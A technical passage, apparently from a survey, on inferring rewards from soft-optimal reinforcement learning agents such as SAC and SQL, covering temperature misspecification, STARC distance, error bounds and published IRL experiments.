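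Skalse and Abate's version of the result lets the agent's temperature depend on its reward, as long as the temperature is the same in every state. This covers automatic tuning in SAC, which sets a higher α when rewards are larger, provided the agent has adjusted to its final α.

The proof requires c r to be among the rewards the observer considers. Suppose a robot can fetch an object at a cost of 1, and the observer knows the cost but not the object's value θ. The true value is 1.2, so at α = 0.2 the robot fetches the object 73% of the time. An observer who assumes α = 0.4 infers a net gain of 0.4 instead of 0.2. Since the cost is fixed at 1, the observer infers a value of 1.4 instead of doubling both the value and the cost. If the cost later rises to 1.3, the robot should not fetch the object, but the inferred reward favors fetching it.

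A prior or a limit on the size of rewards can cause the same problem. Suppose the observer assumes that all rewards lie between −1 and 1, so no two can differ by more than 2. The better action is worth 1.6 more than the other in one state and 0.8 more in a second state. An observer who assumes twice the true temperature would infer differences of 3.2 and 1.6, but the limit reduces the first to 2. Under the true rewards, a 60% chance of the first gain is worth more than the second for certain (0.96 against 0.8), but the inferred rewards reverse this (1.2 against 1.6). A Gaussian prior has the same effect more gradually, by pulling large rewards toward zero.

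### The error formula

Now suppose the observer knows α but the trained policy π differs from the soft-optimal policy π*. Applying the inversion formula to both policies with the same V and subtracting gives

inferred reward − true reward = α ( log π(a|s) − log π*(a|s) )

up to potential shaping. So an error in a log-probability matters less for the inferred reward at a low temperature. For an agent that follows its critic's Boltzmann policy exactly, this cancels the extra sensitivity of the policy to errors in the values. If every soft Q-value is within e of the truth, the log-probabilities are off by at most 2e/α, and the inferred reward by at most 2e. With e = 0.05, that is 0.1 per step at any temperature. Over a long task the errors can still add up, to as much as 10 units of return at γ = 0.99.

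More data does not correct such errors. The average of log π − log π* over the agent's own actions is the reverse KL divergence D from the trained policy to the soft-optimal one. So after n observations, the fitted reward is typically about exp(nD) times as likely as the true one to have produced the data. For D = 0.03 nats, this factor is less than 2 after 20 observations but about 10¹³ after 1,000. The observer becomes certain of a wrong reward, although with a divergence this small it may be only slightly wrong.

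### STARC distance

To measure the error in an inferred reward, an observer needs a distance that ignores changes that don't affect how the reward ranks policies. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that Euclidean distance is unsuitable because it can be large between rewards that rank policies identically, such as a reward and a large positive multiple of it. It can also be small between rewards that rank policies in opposite orders, such as a tiny reward and its negative.

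They propose a family of distances that standardize both rewards first. In the version that Skalse and Abate use, the calculation has three steps:

1. Among all rewards that differ from R by shaping and redistribution, take the one with the smallest Euclidean length.
2. Divide it by its length, unless it is zero.
3. Take half the Euclidean distance between the two standardized rewards.

The distance is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. It is 0.5 when the angle between the standardized rewards is 60 degrees and 0.71 when they are at right angles.

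STARC distance also limits how much true return an observer can lose by trusting the inferred reward. Suppose the observer replaces one policy with another that scores at least as high under the inferred reward. The loss in true return, as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst possible returns, is at most a constant times the STARC distance. Skalse and colleagues prove a matching lower bound on the worst such loss, so when the distance is large, there is always some replacement that causes a large loss. The constants in both bounds depend on the environment.

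### A temperature that varies between states

If the agent's effective temperature differs between states, no single rescaling corrects the inferred reward. Suppose an agent starts in state A or state B, chooses between two actions, and then the episode ends. In state A, the better action is worth 1 more than the other, and the effective temperature is 0.4. In state B, it is worth 0.6 more, and the effective temperature is 0.1. The agent picks the better action 92% of the time in A and 99.8% of the time in B.

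An observer who assumes a temperature of 0.2 everywhere infers reward differences of 0.5 in A and 1.2 in B. Someone who could get only one of the two choices right should prioritize the one in A, but would prioritize the one in B if they relied on the inferred reward. The STARC distance between the true and inferred rewards is 0.31.

The observer still identifies the better action in each state but misjudges trade-offs between states. A researcher who has the true Q-values can correct this by measuring the effective temperature in each state. Multiplying the log-odds by that temperature gives the correct differences in Q-value.

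### A missing peak

A Gaussian actor that covers one of two equal, well-separated peaks has a KL divergence of ln 2 nats from its target. A reward with only that peak gives each recorded action twice the probability density that the true reward does. After 20 observations in the same state, the likelihood ratio is 2²⁰, or about a million to one, in favor of the one-peak reward. An observer who started out 99.9% sure of the true reward would then be about 0.1% sure of it.

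The evidence builds up more slowly when the peaks are unequal and the agent covers the larger one. If that peak holds 73% of the target's probability, 20 observations favor the one-peak reward by about 500 to one.

The inferred reward can be badly wrong at the peak the agent's policy misses. Suppose the peaks are at −0.5 and 0.5, with a curvature of 20 and α = 0.2. Extending the Gaussian's log-density to the missed peak makes actions there appear to be worth 10 less than those at the peak the agent uses, although they are equally good.

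The error can't be detected from the agent's behavior in earlier states. The restricted actor lowers the critic's value for the two-peak state by α ln 2, so the agent enters that state less often. Removing a peak from the reward lowers the state's soft value by the same amount. The one-peak reward is therefore consistent with both the agent's choices in the state and how often it goes there.

Inferring a reward with one peak when the true reward has two does no harm if the observer only wants a good policy for the same task, because the best action under the inferred reward is also among the best under the true one. The error matters if the action at the peak the agent used later becomes unavailable. Recordings from several independently trained agents could reveal the error, because some of the actors may settle on the other peak.

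### The wrong kind of Q-function

An observer who applies the hard-Boltzmann likelihood to a perfectly trained SAC or SQL agent mistakes entropy bonuses for reward. In the ten-action example, the agent picks R 79% of the time, so the log-odds of R against L are 1.30. At α = 0.2, the observer infers that R leads to 0.26 more reward than L, when it actually leads to 0.2 less.

The error of 0.46 equals the entropy bonus, α log 10. Changing β would not help, because the agent picks R more often and, with any positive β, this implies a preference for R. In this example a policy's return depends only on how often it picks L, so the inferred reward ranks all policies in reverse order, which gives the maximum STARC distance of 1.

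The opposite mistake can also reverse a preference. Suppose each of the ten later actions is worth 1.3, so R is better than L by 0.3. A hard-Boltzmann agent picks R 82% of the time. An observer who assumes soft optimality subtracts an entropy bonus of 0.46 that never influenced the agent, and concludes that R is worse than L by 0.16.

In longer tasks the bonus can be much larger, but only differences in the bonus between actions affect the agent's choices. The observer can avoid the error by using the soft-optimal likelihood.

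### Rare actions

The error in the inferred reward depends on the ratio between the estimated and true probabilities of an action, because the error formula contains a logarithm. Suppose α is 0.2 and an observer estimates a probability of 45% for an action that the agent takes 50% of the time. The inferred reward for that action is then off by only 0.02. If the observer instead estimates one in a million for an action that the agent takes once in a thousand times, the error is 1.4. Yet if there are only two actions, the KL divergence between the true and estimated policies in this second case is less than 0.01 nats in either direction.

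Errors in the estimated probabilities of rare actions are hard to avoid when the observer has only recordings of the agent. If the agent takes an action with probability 0.001 in some state, there is a 61% chance that it never takes that action in 500 visits. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the probability is then zero, which makes the inferred reward minus infinity. If the observer sets a minimum probability to avoid this, that minimum determines the inferred reward for the action.

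A researcher with access to the policy network can read a rare action's log-probability directly. This removes the sampling error, but the log-probability may still be inaccurate because the agent seldom tries that action during training.

### What each model tolerates

Skalse and Abate's 2023 paper gives exact conditions under which a wrong behavioral model is harmless by each of two standards. The weaker standard requires the inferred reward to have the same optimal policies as the true reward, and the stronger one requires it to rank all policies in the same order. The conditions assume finitely many states and actions, unlimited data and no restriction on the reward.

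| Model the observer assumes | Actual behavior that still gives the right optimal policies | Actual behavior that still gives the right ranking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain optimality | None other than the assumed behavior | None, even if the model is correct |
| Hard-Boltzmann | Any policy that takes every action sometimes and the optimal actions most often | Hard-Boltzmann at any temperature that is the same in every state |
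| Soft-optimal | No simple description | Soft-optimal at any temperature that is the same in every state |

The hard-Boltzmann model can meet the weaker standard despite large errors in the policy. The inferred hard Q-function is highest for the actions that the agent takes most often. If those are the truly optimal actions, the inferred reward has the right optimal policies, however inaccurate the other probabilities are. The temperature could therefore vary between states, as long as the agent's values exclude entropy.

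Soft-optimal agents fall outside this class because they may prefer a suboptimal action, as the ten-action agent prefers R. Before using the hard-Boltzmann model on a SAC or SQL agent, an observer therefore has to check that the agent's most likely action also has the highest hard Q-value.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replace the yes-or-no standards with STARC distance. They prove that the inferred reward is guaranteed to be within ε of the true reward if and only if the agent always behaves as the assumed model predicts for some reward within ε of the true one. This condition is hard to check from behavior. In an experiment on a small task, a researcher could check it for one agent by calculating the reward for which the trained policy is soft-optimal, then calculating that reward's STARC distance from the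 training reward.

Looking for the simplest explanation of an agent's recorded behavior does not reliably separate its reward from its deviations from Boltzmann rationality. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that an algorithm that looks for the simplest combination of reward and behavioral model will always admit degenerate answers. Researchers who study artificial agents can also use the training code, the critic and the temperature as evidence.

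### Small deviations and wrong discounts

In their 2024 paper on sensitivity, Skalse and Abate also prove that even a tiny error in the policy can reverse the inferred reward. Suppose two actions have rewards of 0.001 and −0.001. At α = 0.2, the agent takes the better one 50.25% of the time. If a small deviation lowers this to 49.75%, the observer infers the opposite preference, and the STARC distance between the true and inferred rewards is 1.

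Their theorem covers every model in which the policy changes continuously with the reward, including both Boltzmann models. For such a model, no limit on the policy error, however strict, guarantees a STARC distance below 1. Excluding small rewards doesn't help if the observer still allows every reward of some fixed length, because a large reward can consist almost entirely of shaping, leaving the part that influences the agent's choices as small as before.

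The theorem is much less worrying for an agent with clear preferences. If the observer also knows the temperature and can rule out rewards whose shaping-free part is very small or very large, a small enough policy error guarantees a small reward error in a finite task. How small the policy error must be depends on the task.

A slightly wrong discount can be just as harmful in the worst case. Skalse and Abate prove that, in any environment where actions affect the next state, no two different discounts are close enough to guarantee a STARC distance below 0.5. In their explanation, an agent can reach a goal directly or through a middle state. Suppose the agent's discount is 0.98. Adding 98 to the reward for entering the middle state and subtracting 100 from the reward for leaving it doesn't change the agent's choices, since 0.98 × 100 = 98. Under a discount of 0.99, the same change makes the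 detour worse by 1, which may reverse the preferred route.

In the example, shaping terms must be around 100 to produce an error of 1. If they can't exceed 1, the error is at most 0.01. Researchers can also usually read the discount from the training code. Unfinished training could still cause a similar problem, because a partly trained agent may give later rewards too little weight, as if its discount were lower.

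Skalse and Abate prove the same result for wrong transition probabilities. Suppose an action gives a reward of 10 for one outcome and −10 for the other. Its expected reward is 0 if the outcomes are equally likely, but 2 if the first has a probability of 60%. Rewards that depend only on the state and action avoid this problem, but shaping still depends on the transitions. If the agent was trained in a simulator, the researcher can avoid the error by using the simulator's transition probabilities.

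### A more favorable bound

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more optimistic conclusion under stronger assumptions. They describe the reward with a few parameters θ, which they estimate by maximum likelihood. Their Boltzmann model uses soft Q-values, so it is the soft-optimal policy.

Hong and colleagues show that a small error in the assumed policy can cause a large error in the inferred reward. For any continuous-action task, any recording and any permitted model error, they can construct an agent whose policy is within that error of the assumed model, but whose inferred reward parameters have a squared error of more than half the largest possible value. Their construction adds a very narrow spike of probability at each recorded action. The spikes hold almost no probability in total, so the KL divergence stays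 small, but the recording contains only actions from the spikes. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, and an ordinary Gaussian actor is too smooth to produce such spikes.

Their positive result is

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average D( π ‖ π_model )

where π_model is the policy that the observer's model predicts for the true reward. The constant c measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves as θ changes. With unlimited data, the bound follows in two steps. The estimate θ̂ has a higher average log-likelihood than the true θ, and the difference is at most D(π ‖ π_model), because no model can fit the data better than the agent's own policy does. If the log-likelihood has a curvature of at least c, this difference is also at least (c/2)(θ̂ − θ)². Combining the two inequalities gives the bound.

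This divergence is the same average reverse KL that appears in the soft-return identity. So if the conditions hold, an agent's shortfall in soft return also bounds the error in the reward inferred from its policy.

The curvature condition is demanding, especially at low temperatures. Suppose θ, the difference in value between two actions, can be anywhere from −1 to 1. At α = 0.2, the smallest curvature in this range is 0.17. A divergence of 0.03 nats then limits the error in θ to 0.6, while a divergence of 0.5 nats gives a limit larger than the whole range. At α = 0.02, the smallest curvature is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹, and the bound is too loose to be useful because the agent can take the better action so consistently that its choices provide very little information about how much better that action is.

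The theorem as stated requires this curvature in every state, a condition that fails wherever the choice of action doesn't depend on θ. The short derivation above needs the curvature only on average over the data. Hong and colleagues give a small navigation problem that also violates the condition. Going up is the best first move when θ is below 4 or above 6 but not in between, so the log-likelihood has two peaks.

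They also assume that only one value of θ fits the data best. Cao and colleagues' result implies that this is never true of an unrestricted reward, so the observer must already know the reward's form well enough to exclude shaping. Skalse and Abate criticize this assumption and the use of Euclidean distance between parameters. Both objections are fair for general rewards, but they matter less when a researcher knows everything about the reward except, for example, the position of a goal.

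For a wrong discount, Hong and colleagues bound the KL divergence by

2 |A| R_max |γ₁ − γ₂| / ( (1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂) )

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max the largest reward. The bound shrinks to zero as the discounts approach each other, whereas the worst case of Skalse and Abate does not. The difference comes from the limit on the size of rewards and the restricted form of the reward. But with four actions, rewards of up to 1 and discounts of 0.98 and 0.99, the bound is 400 nats, far too large to be useful.

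### How much data an observer needs

Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, study how sampling error affects the inferred reward when there are continuous states and finitely many actions. They remove the ambiguity in V by choosing the V that minimizes the average squared reward over the states and actions the agent visits, which gives exactly one reward for each policy.

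Their method first fits a policy to the recording by penalized maximum likelihood and then applies the inversion formula with this choice of V. With known transitions, they prove that, with high probability and up to a constant factor,

average squared reward error ≤ α² ( log(1/p_min) + 2 ) × ( Δ + Cτ/N )

Here N is the length of the recording, and τ measures how many steps it takes before the agent's state no longer depends much on where it started. Δ is the error that remains with the best policy the observer's network can represent, including the penalty. C grows with the complexity of the network and with log(1/p_min), where p_min is the smallest probability the fitted policy may give to any action.

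The factor containing p_min grows as actions become rarer. If there are four actions and the soft Q-values in a state differ by at most 1, the soft-optimal policy takes every action at least 0.22% of the time at α = 0.2. Using this as p_min makes the factor 8. At α = 0.02, the guaranteed minimum is about 6 × 10⁻²³ and the factor is 53. The factor stays moderate because it depends on p_min only logarithmically. But the average weights each action by how often the agent takes it, so a small average error can hide a large error for an action the agent almost never takes.

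The number of state dimensions d has a much larger effect. If the soft Q-values have β continuous derivatives, roughly speaking, the squared error falls as N^(−2β/(d + 2β)), apart from logarithmic factors. With β = 1, cutting the squared error tenfold takes 100 times as much data in two dimensions and 100,000 times as much in eight. Belomestny and colleagues also prove a lower bound with the same power of N, so no other method can do substantially better in the worst case. A researcher who can query the policy network in any state avoids much of this data requirement.

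These guarantees apply to the reward that explains the agent's actual policy. If the actor has missed a peak, a longer recording brings the estimate closer to the one-peak reward.

When the transitions are unknown, the observer has to approximate them too. In the analysis by Belomestny and colleagues, an error in the approximated transitions can cause an error in the inferred reward that is 2γ/(1 − γ) times as large, or 198 times at γ = 0.99.

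## Experiments that recover rewards from trained agents

Such bounds describe worst cases and don't show how large the errors usually are. A researcher can measure the typical error by training an agent on a known reward, inferring a reward from its behavior and comparing the two. Few published experiments do exactly this. Some use behavior from planning programs instead of trained agents, and many measure only how well a new agent performs after training on the inferred reward.

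### Planners with known biases

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated nine kinds of decision-maker and measured how well an observer could infer their rewards. Each was a planner that calculated its policy from its own version of the Bellman equation, not an agent trained through experience. One maximized reward, one followed a Boltzmann policy, and the others had biases such as optimism about chance events or a short planning horizon.

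The tasks were 20 random MDPs with ten states, two actions and 64 candidate rewards. The observer computed the exact posterior from up to 30 recorded actions. The score was the log loss, which is the negative log of the posterior probability of the true reward. If all 64 rewards are equally likely at first, an observer who learns nothing scores log 64, or 4.16 nats.

Given the correct model of each demonstrator and 30 actions, the observer learned more from the Boltzmann planner at β = 10 than from the perfect planner. When the observer instead assumed the Boltzmann model for demonstrators with other biases, its log loss rose sharply, and it could do worse than with no data. In many cases, assuming the right kind of bias with the wrong strength still worked much better than assuming the Boltzmann model.

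One of the planners stops after a fixed number of sweeps of value iteration, so distant rewards have no effect on its choices. In a small grid, it goes to a nearby reward and ignores a larger one farther away. An observer who assumes the Boltzmann model concludes that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one. A partly trained soft Q-learning agent resembles this planner, so an observer could make the same mistake about it.

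The study is less informative about fully trained SAC and SQL agents because none of its demonstrators was soft-optimal. Its Boltzmann planner values actions by the expected reward of its own noisy behavior, as Jain and colleagues' agents do.

Chan, Critch and Dragan also simulated a car merging into traffic, with a planner that looked three, five or seven steps ahead. With four candidate rewards, a log loss of log 4, or 1.386, means the observer learned nothing. The last two columns come from a separate maximum-likelihood method.

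| Planning horizon | Log loss (nats) | Cosine similarity of inferred and true weights | Normalized return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

At a horizon of seven, all four rewards led to similar driving. At the shorter horizons, the car left the road to overtake when the reward for speed was large enough, so its driving gave some information about that reward.

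At a horizon of seven, the inferred weights were about 70 degrees away from the true ones, yet optimizing the reward they define still gave a normalized return of 0.856. The return was also higher at a horizon of five than at three, although the weights were less accurate. A high return after retraining is therefore weak evidence that the observer found the right reward.

### Tests of the reward and tests of imitation

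A more direct test measures the distance between the learned and true rewards. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) proposes EPIC, a distance that, like STARC, is unaffected by potential shaping. In a maze task, a small EPIC distance from the true reward predicted a high return for agents trained on the learned reward, even in a maze that the observer had not used.

*A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses EPIC on simulated robots. One is Reacher, an arm whose true reward depends on the distance from its fingertip to a target, not on the arm's configuration. Rewards fitted to a single strategy had a large EPIC distance from the true reward, and taking the maximum over the rewards for several strategies reduced it. This fits the earlier suggestion that recordings from several agents could reveal a peak that one agent's policy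 misses.

*IQ-Learn* (2021) reports the correlation between the inferred and true rewards for whole episodes. On Hopper, with ten demonstrations, the correlation was 0.99, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for two other imitation methods, GAIL and SQIL. Because a Hopper episode ends when the robot falls, even a reward that was the same at every step would probably correlate well with the true total.

Many experiments measure only imitation. In *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping*, Wu and Choudhury (2024) used SAC to train imitators inside a maximum entropy IRL method. They added the demonstrations to the replay buffer and used the demonstrator's next actions in the critic's targets. With these changes, the imitators reached 70% of the demonstrator's return 2.13 times as fast on HalfCheetah and 18 times as fast on Hopper. The speedup is useful for imitation, but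 it is not evidence that the inferred reward was more accurate.

### Successive policies as soft improvement steps

Most IRL methods assume that the observed agent has finished learning. *Learning from a Learner* (Jacq, Geist and colleagues, 2019) instead infers the reward from how the agent's policy changes during training. It assumes that each new policy π₂ is an exact soft improvement of the previous policy π₁, as in soft policy iteration. This makes π₂ the Boltzmann policy for the soft Q-function of π₁, which may be far from optimal.

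Because potential shaping can add any function of the state to this Q-function, the observer can set it equal to α log π₂. The equation for evaluating π₁ then becomes

α log π₂(a|s) = r(s,a) + γ E[ α log π₂(a′|s′) − α log π₁(a′|s′) ]

with a′ drawn from π₁. The expectation on the right is minus α times a KL divergence, so up to shaping

r(s,a) = α log π₂(a|s) + αγ E[ D( π₁(·|s′) ‖ π₂(·|s′) ) ]

An observer who treated π₂ as soft-optimal would infer only α log π₂. The divergence corrects for the agent's unfinished learning.

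The ten-action example illustrates the correction when one later action is worth 0.8 and the other nine are worth 0. At α = 0.2 with no discount, a uniformly random agent values R at 0.54, of which 0.08 is expected reward and 0.46 is entropy bonus. After one soft improvement it picks L 91% of the time, compared with 70% for the soft-optimal policy. An observer who knew the other rewards and treated the agent as soft-optimal would conclude that taking R has a reward of −0.29. The divergence between the old and new policies in the second state is 1.45 nats, and 0.2 × 1.45 = 0.29, so the correction removes the error exactly.

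Jacq and colleagues first tested the formula on a small deterministic grid, with α = 0.3 and γ = 0.96. They gave the observer a uniform policy, which had a soft return of −19.7, and its exact soft improvement, which had a soft return of 0.72. An agent trained on the inferred reward scored 5.68, the highest possible. When they looked for a reward that depended only on the state, they recovered the true one up to a small constant. This compared the rewards directly, but the policies were exact and the agent fitted the observer's model perfectly.

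In a harder test, the observer saw only 1,000 state-action pairs from each policy and assumed a temperature of 0.7 instead of the true 0.3. The table gives soft returns, with the last column averaged over ten runs.

| How the observed agent learned | Improvements observed | Agent's best score | Score after training on the inferred reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soft policy iteration | 3 | 4.18 | 4.68 |
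| Soft value iteration | 20 | 3.59 | 4.73 |
| Q-learning | 50 | 3.99 | 3.65 |
| Random steps toward the optimal policy | 10 | 1.76 | 3.95 |

That row comes closest to testing a SQL agent, because soft value iteration is the tabular procedure behind SQL. The wrong temperature may explain part of the shortfall from 5.68. Assuming 0.7 instead of 0.3 multiplies the inferred reward by 2.3, and an agent trained on it at a temperature of 0.3 would act as if its temperature were 0.13.

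The Q-learning agent followed a Boltzmann policy over values that didn't include entropy, so the observer's model corrected for entropy bonuses that had never influenced the agent. This could be why the inferred reward didn't improve on the agent in this case, but the difference is well within the variation between runs.

For simulated robots, Jacq and colleagues observed agents trained with PPO rather than SAC, partly because PPO, unlike SAC, keeps its policy fixed while it collects data. On a scale where the first observed policy scores 0 and the last scores 1, new agents trained on the inferred reward reached 1.54 on Reacher, 1.40 on HalfCheetah and 1.53 on Ant, but −0.99 on Hopper. Jacq and colleagues suspect that Hopper's frequent falls early in training made lying on the ground look rewarding.

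The formula would also have a problem with SAC because the actor changes very little in one update, so the divergence between consecutive policies is almost zero. The inferred reward is then close to α log π, as if the agent had already finished learning. Policies recorded further apart would differ more, but many small updates to the actor and critic do not add up to one exact soft improvement.

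### Successive policies as gradient steps

Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, assume that each update moves the policy's parameters θ along the gradient of expected return. They also assume that the reward is a sum of known features with unknown weights ωᵢ. The change in the parameters is then

θ_new − θ_old = η Σ ωᵢ ∇ψᵢ(θ_old)

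where η is the learning rate and ψᵢ is the expected discounted total of feature i. The observer estimates the gradients from recorded behavior and finds the weights by least squares. A policy usually has many more parameters than the reward has weights, so a single update can be enough. If the learning rates are unknown, the observer alternates between estimating them and estimating the weights.

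This objective has no entropy bonus. A researcher could add one by treating the policy's entropy as another feature, and that feature's weight would then estimate α.

Ramponi and colleagues directly compared inferred and true reward weights for one agent, which learned a Boltzmann policy by policy gradient on a grid with five types of region. The observer knew the policy's parameters. It recovered the weights accurately from one update when it had enough recorded trajectories, but needed several updates when it had only five trajectories per policy.

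Their other tests measured the return after training on the inferred reward. On the grid, the gradient method worked for agents trained by policy gradient, Q-learning, soft policy improvement and soft value iteration. Jacq and colleagues' method failed for the policy-gradient agent and needed more updates for Q-learning and soft value iteration. It failed again on Hopper, where the gradient method succeeded with an agent trained by PPO. But the gradient method had a much easier problem there, because it only had to weight two features (the robot's movement and the squared size of its action), while the other method had to fit a neural network.

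*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) also uses gradient steps, for agents trained with the policy-gradient method REINFORCE, but it requires the observer to know the learning rate.

### SAC as the imitator in adversarial IRL

Adversarial IRL trains a classifier to distinguish the demonstrator's actions from those of an imitator, while the imitator learns to make them indistinguishable. The classifier contains a reward function, which is the method's estimate of the demonstrator's reward, and a separate shaping term. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studies the effect of training the imitator with SAC.

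On four simulated robots, imitators trained with SAC learned faster than those trained with PPO and came close to the demonstrators' returns. The demonstrators were also trained with SAC, but the tests measured only the imitators' returns.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested whether the inferred rewards transferred by using them to train new agents in altered mazes and on four-legged robots with disabled or longer legs. Rewards inferred with a SAC imitator led to low returns. Rewards inferred with a PPO imitator worked much better, and new agents trained on them with SAC earned returns close to those of agents trained on the true reward.

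To explain this, they prove that if a SAC imitator reproduces the behavior of a demonstrator that maximizes reward alone, the inferred reward is

r′(s) = r(s) + shaping − γα E[ H(π(·|s′)) ]

where r is the true reward. The inferred reward subtracts the entropy bonus that the imitator expects at the next step. This bonus depends on the environment's dynamics, so the inferred reward may be wrong in a new environment.

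The theorem does not count against using the soft-optimal model for SAC demonstrators, because if the demonstrator is soft-optimal at the same temperature, its own Q-function contains the same bonus. The two bonuses then cancel, leaving only shaping. The explanation is incomplete for demonstrators that maximize reward. With finitely many actions and a single best one in each state, the demonstrator's entropy is zero and the extra term disappears, but a soft-optimal imitator still could not match the policy exactly under any finite reward. The experiments are good evidence that the choice of imitator matters, but weaker evidence that the extra term is the cause.

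### Scoring an agent against the nearest soft-optimal policy

Measures of goal-directedness quantify how well a goal explains an agent's behavior. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare how well two policies predict the agent's actions: the soft-optimal policy for a given reward and a uniformly random policy. Their score is

MEG(π) = max over β of E[ Σ ( log π_β(a|s) + log |A| ) ]

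where π_β is the soft-optimal policy at temperature 1/β, |A| is the number of actions, and the sum runs over the agent's decisions. In their example, a mouse that moves toward cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19 nats, and one that always does so scores 0.69. Multiplying the reward by a constant doesn't change the score, because the best β adjusts.

An agent can fit a soft-optimal policy well and still score low. The mouse that scores 0.19 matches a soft-optimal policy exactly, but that policy is fairly random. The score equals the agent's KL divergence from the uniform policy minus its KL divergence from the best-fitting soft-optimal policy, both summed over decisions. The second divergence measures the fit, so a researcher can calculate it separately.

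The earlier agent picks the better action 80% of the time in each of two choices, although that action is worth 1 more in the first and only 0.1 more in the second. Its divergence from uniform is 0.385 nats and its score is 0.234, so it is 0.151 nats from the nearest soft-optimal policy. Nearly all of that distance comes from the second choice.

MacDermott and colleagues extend the score to cases where the reward is unknown by also maximizing over a class of rewards. The class has to be restricted, because otherwise almost every policy has some reward that fits it exactly.

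Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, estimate how much more likely a policy is to arise from near-optimal planning for a random reward than from choosing a policy at random. The planned policies are near-optimal rather than soft-optimal, so this estimate does not measure how close a policy is to a Boltzmann policy.

### Reconstructing the training rewards of language models

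In experiments on language models, the training reward is often known, but the models were trained with PPO rather than SAC or SQL. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-2-7B on five known reward models, with a penalty for deviating from a baseline model. The ideal policy for this objective multiplies the baseline's probability of each response by an exponential of its reward, so it is a Boltzmann policy relative to the baseline. To infer the rewards, they trained an observer to pick out the trained model's response from a set that included four baseline responses. The inferred rewards had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 with the true rewards and matched them on 84% to 88% of pairwise comparisons. In a separate imitation test judged by GPT-4, responses from models retrained on the inferred rewards were preferred to those from the original trained models 46% to 49% of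 the time. *Insights from the Inverse* uses a maximum-margin method, which requires the trained model's outputs to score higher than the baseline's but assumes no Boltzmann form. In a toy task with a 70-million-parameter Pythia model, the inferred reward had a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.40 with the true reward. On a larger toxicity task, the inferred rewards classified text with 84% accuracy for the 70-million-parameter model and 89% for a 410-million-parameter one, but this measures agreement with toxicity labels rather than with the training reward.

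### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to have inferred rewards from both trained SAC or SQL agents and the exact soft-optimal policy for the same task and compared the errors. Jacq and colleagues' soft value iteration test comes close, but it used tables instead of neural networks and measured return instead of reward error.

A suitable experiment could use grids with about 100 states, four actions and some randomness in the transitions. Other tasks could have one continuous action dimension, which the researcher would divide finely enough to solve the task almost exactly. The researcher would fix α at 0.2 in some runs and 0.02 in others, find the soft-optimal policies by soft Q-iteration, and train several SAC and SQL agents on each task.

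The researcher would then read each policy's log-probabilities in every state, apply the inversion formula and calculate the STARC distance between the inferred reward and the true reward. In the discrete tasks this distance is zero for the exact policy, so any error in the reward inferred from a trained agent must come from its training. Inferring the reward from recordings of 1,000 and 100,000 actions instead would add sampling error. The researcher would use recordings of the exact policy to estimate how much of the total error comes from sampling.

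Changing one part of the agent at a time would help locate the cause. Training an actor on the exact soft Q-values would isolate the actor's errors, and using the critic's Boltzmann policy in place of the actor would isolate the critic's errors. Copies of the agent saved during training would show the effect of unfinished training, and further runs could tune or anneal α. The researcher should also repeat each inference with the hard-Boltzmann likelihood. If this likelihood produces large errors even for the exact soft-optimal policy, as in the ten-action example, better training will not remove them.
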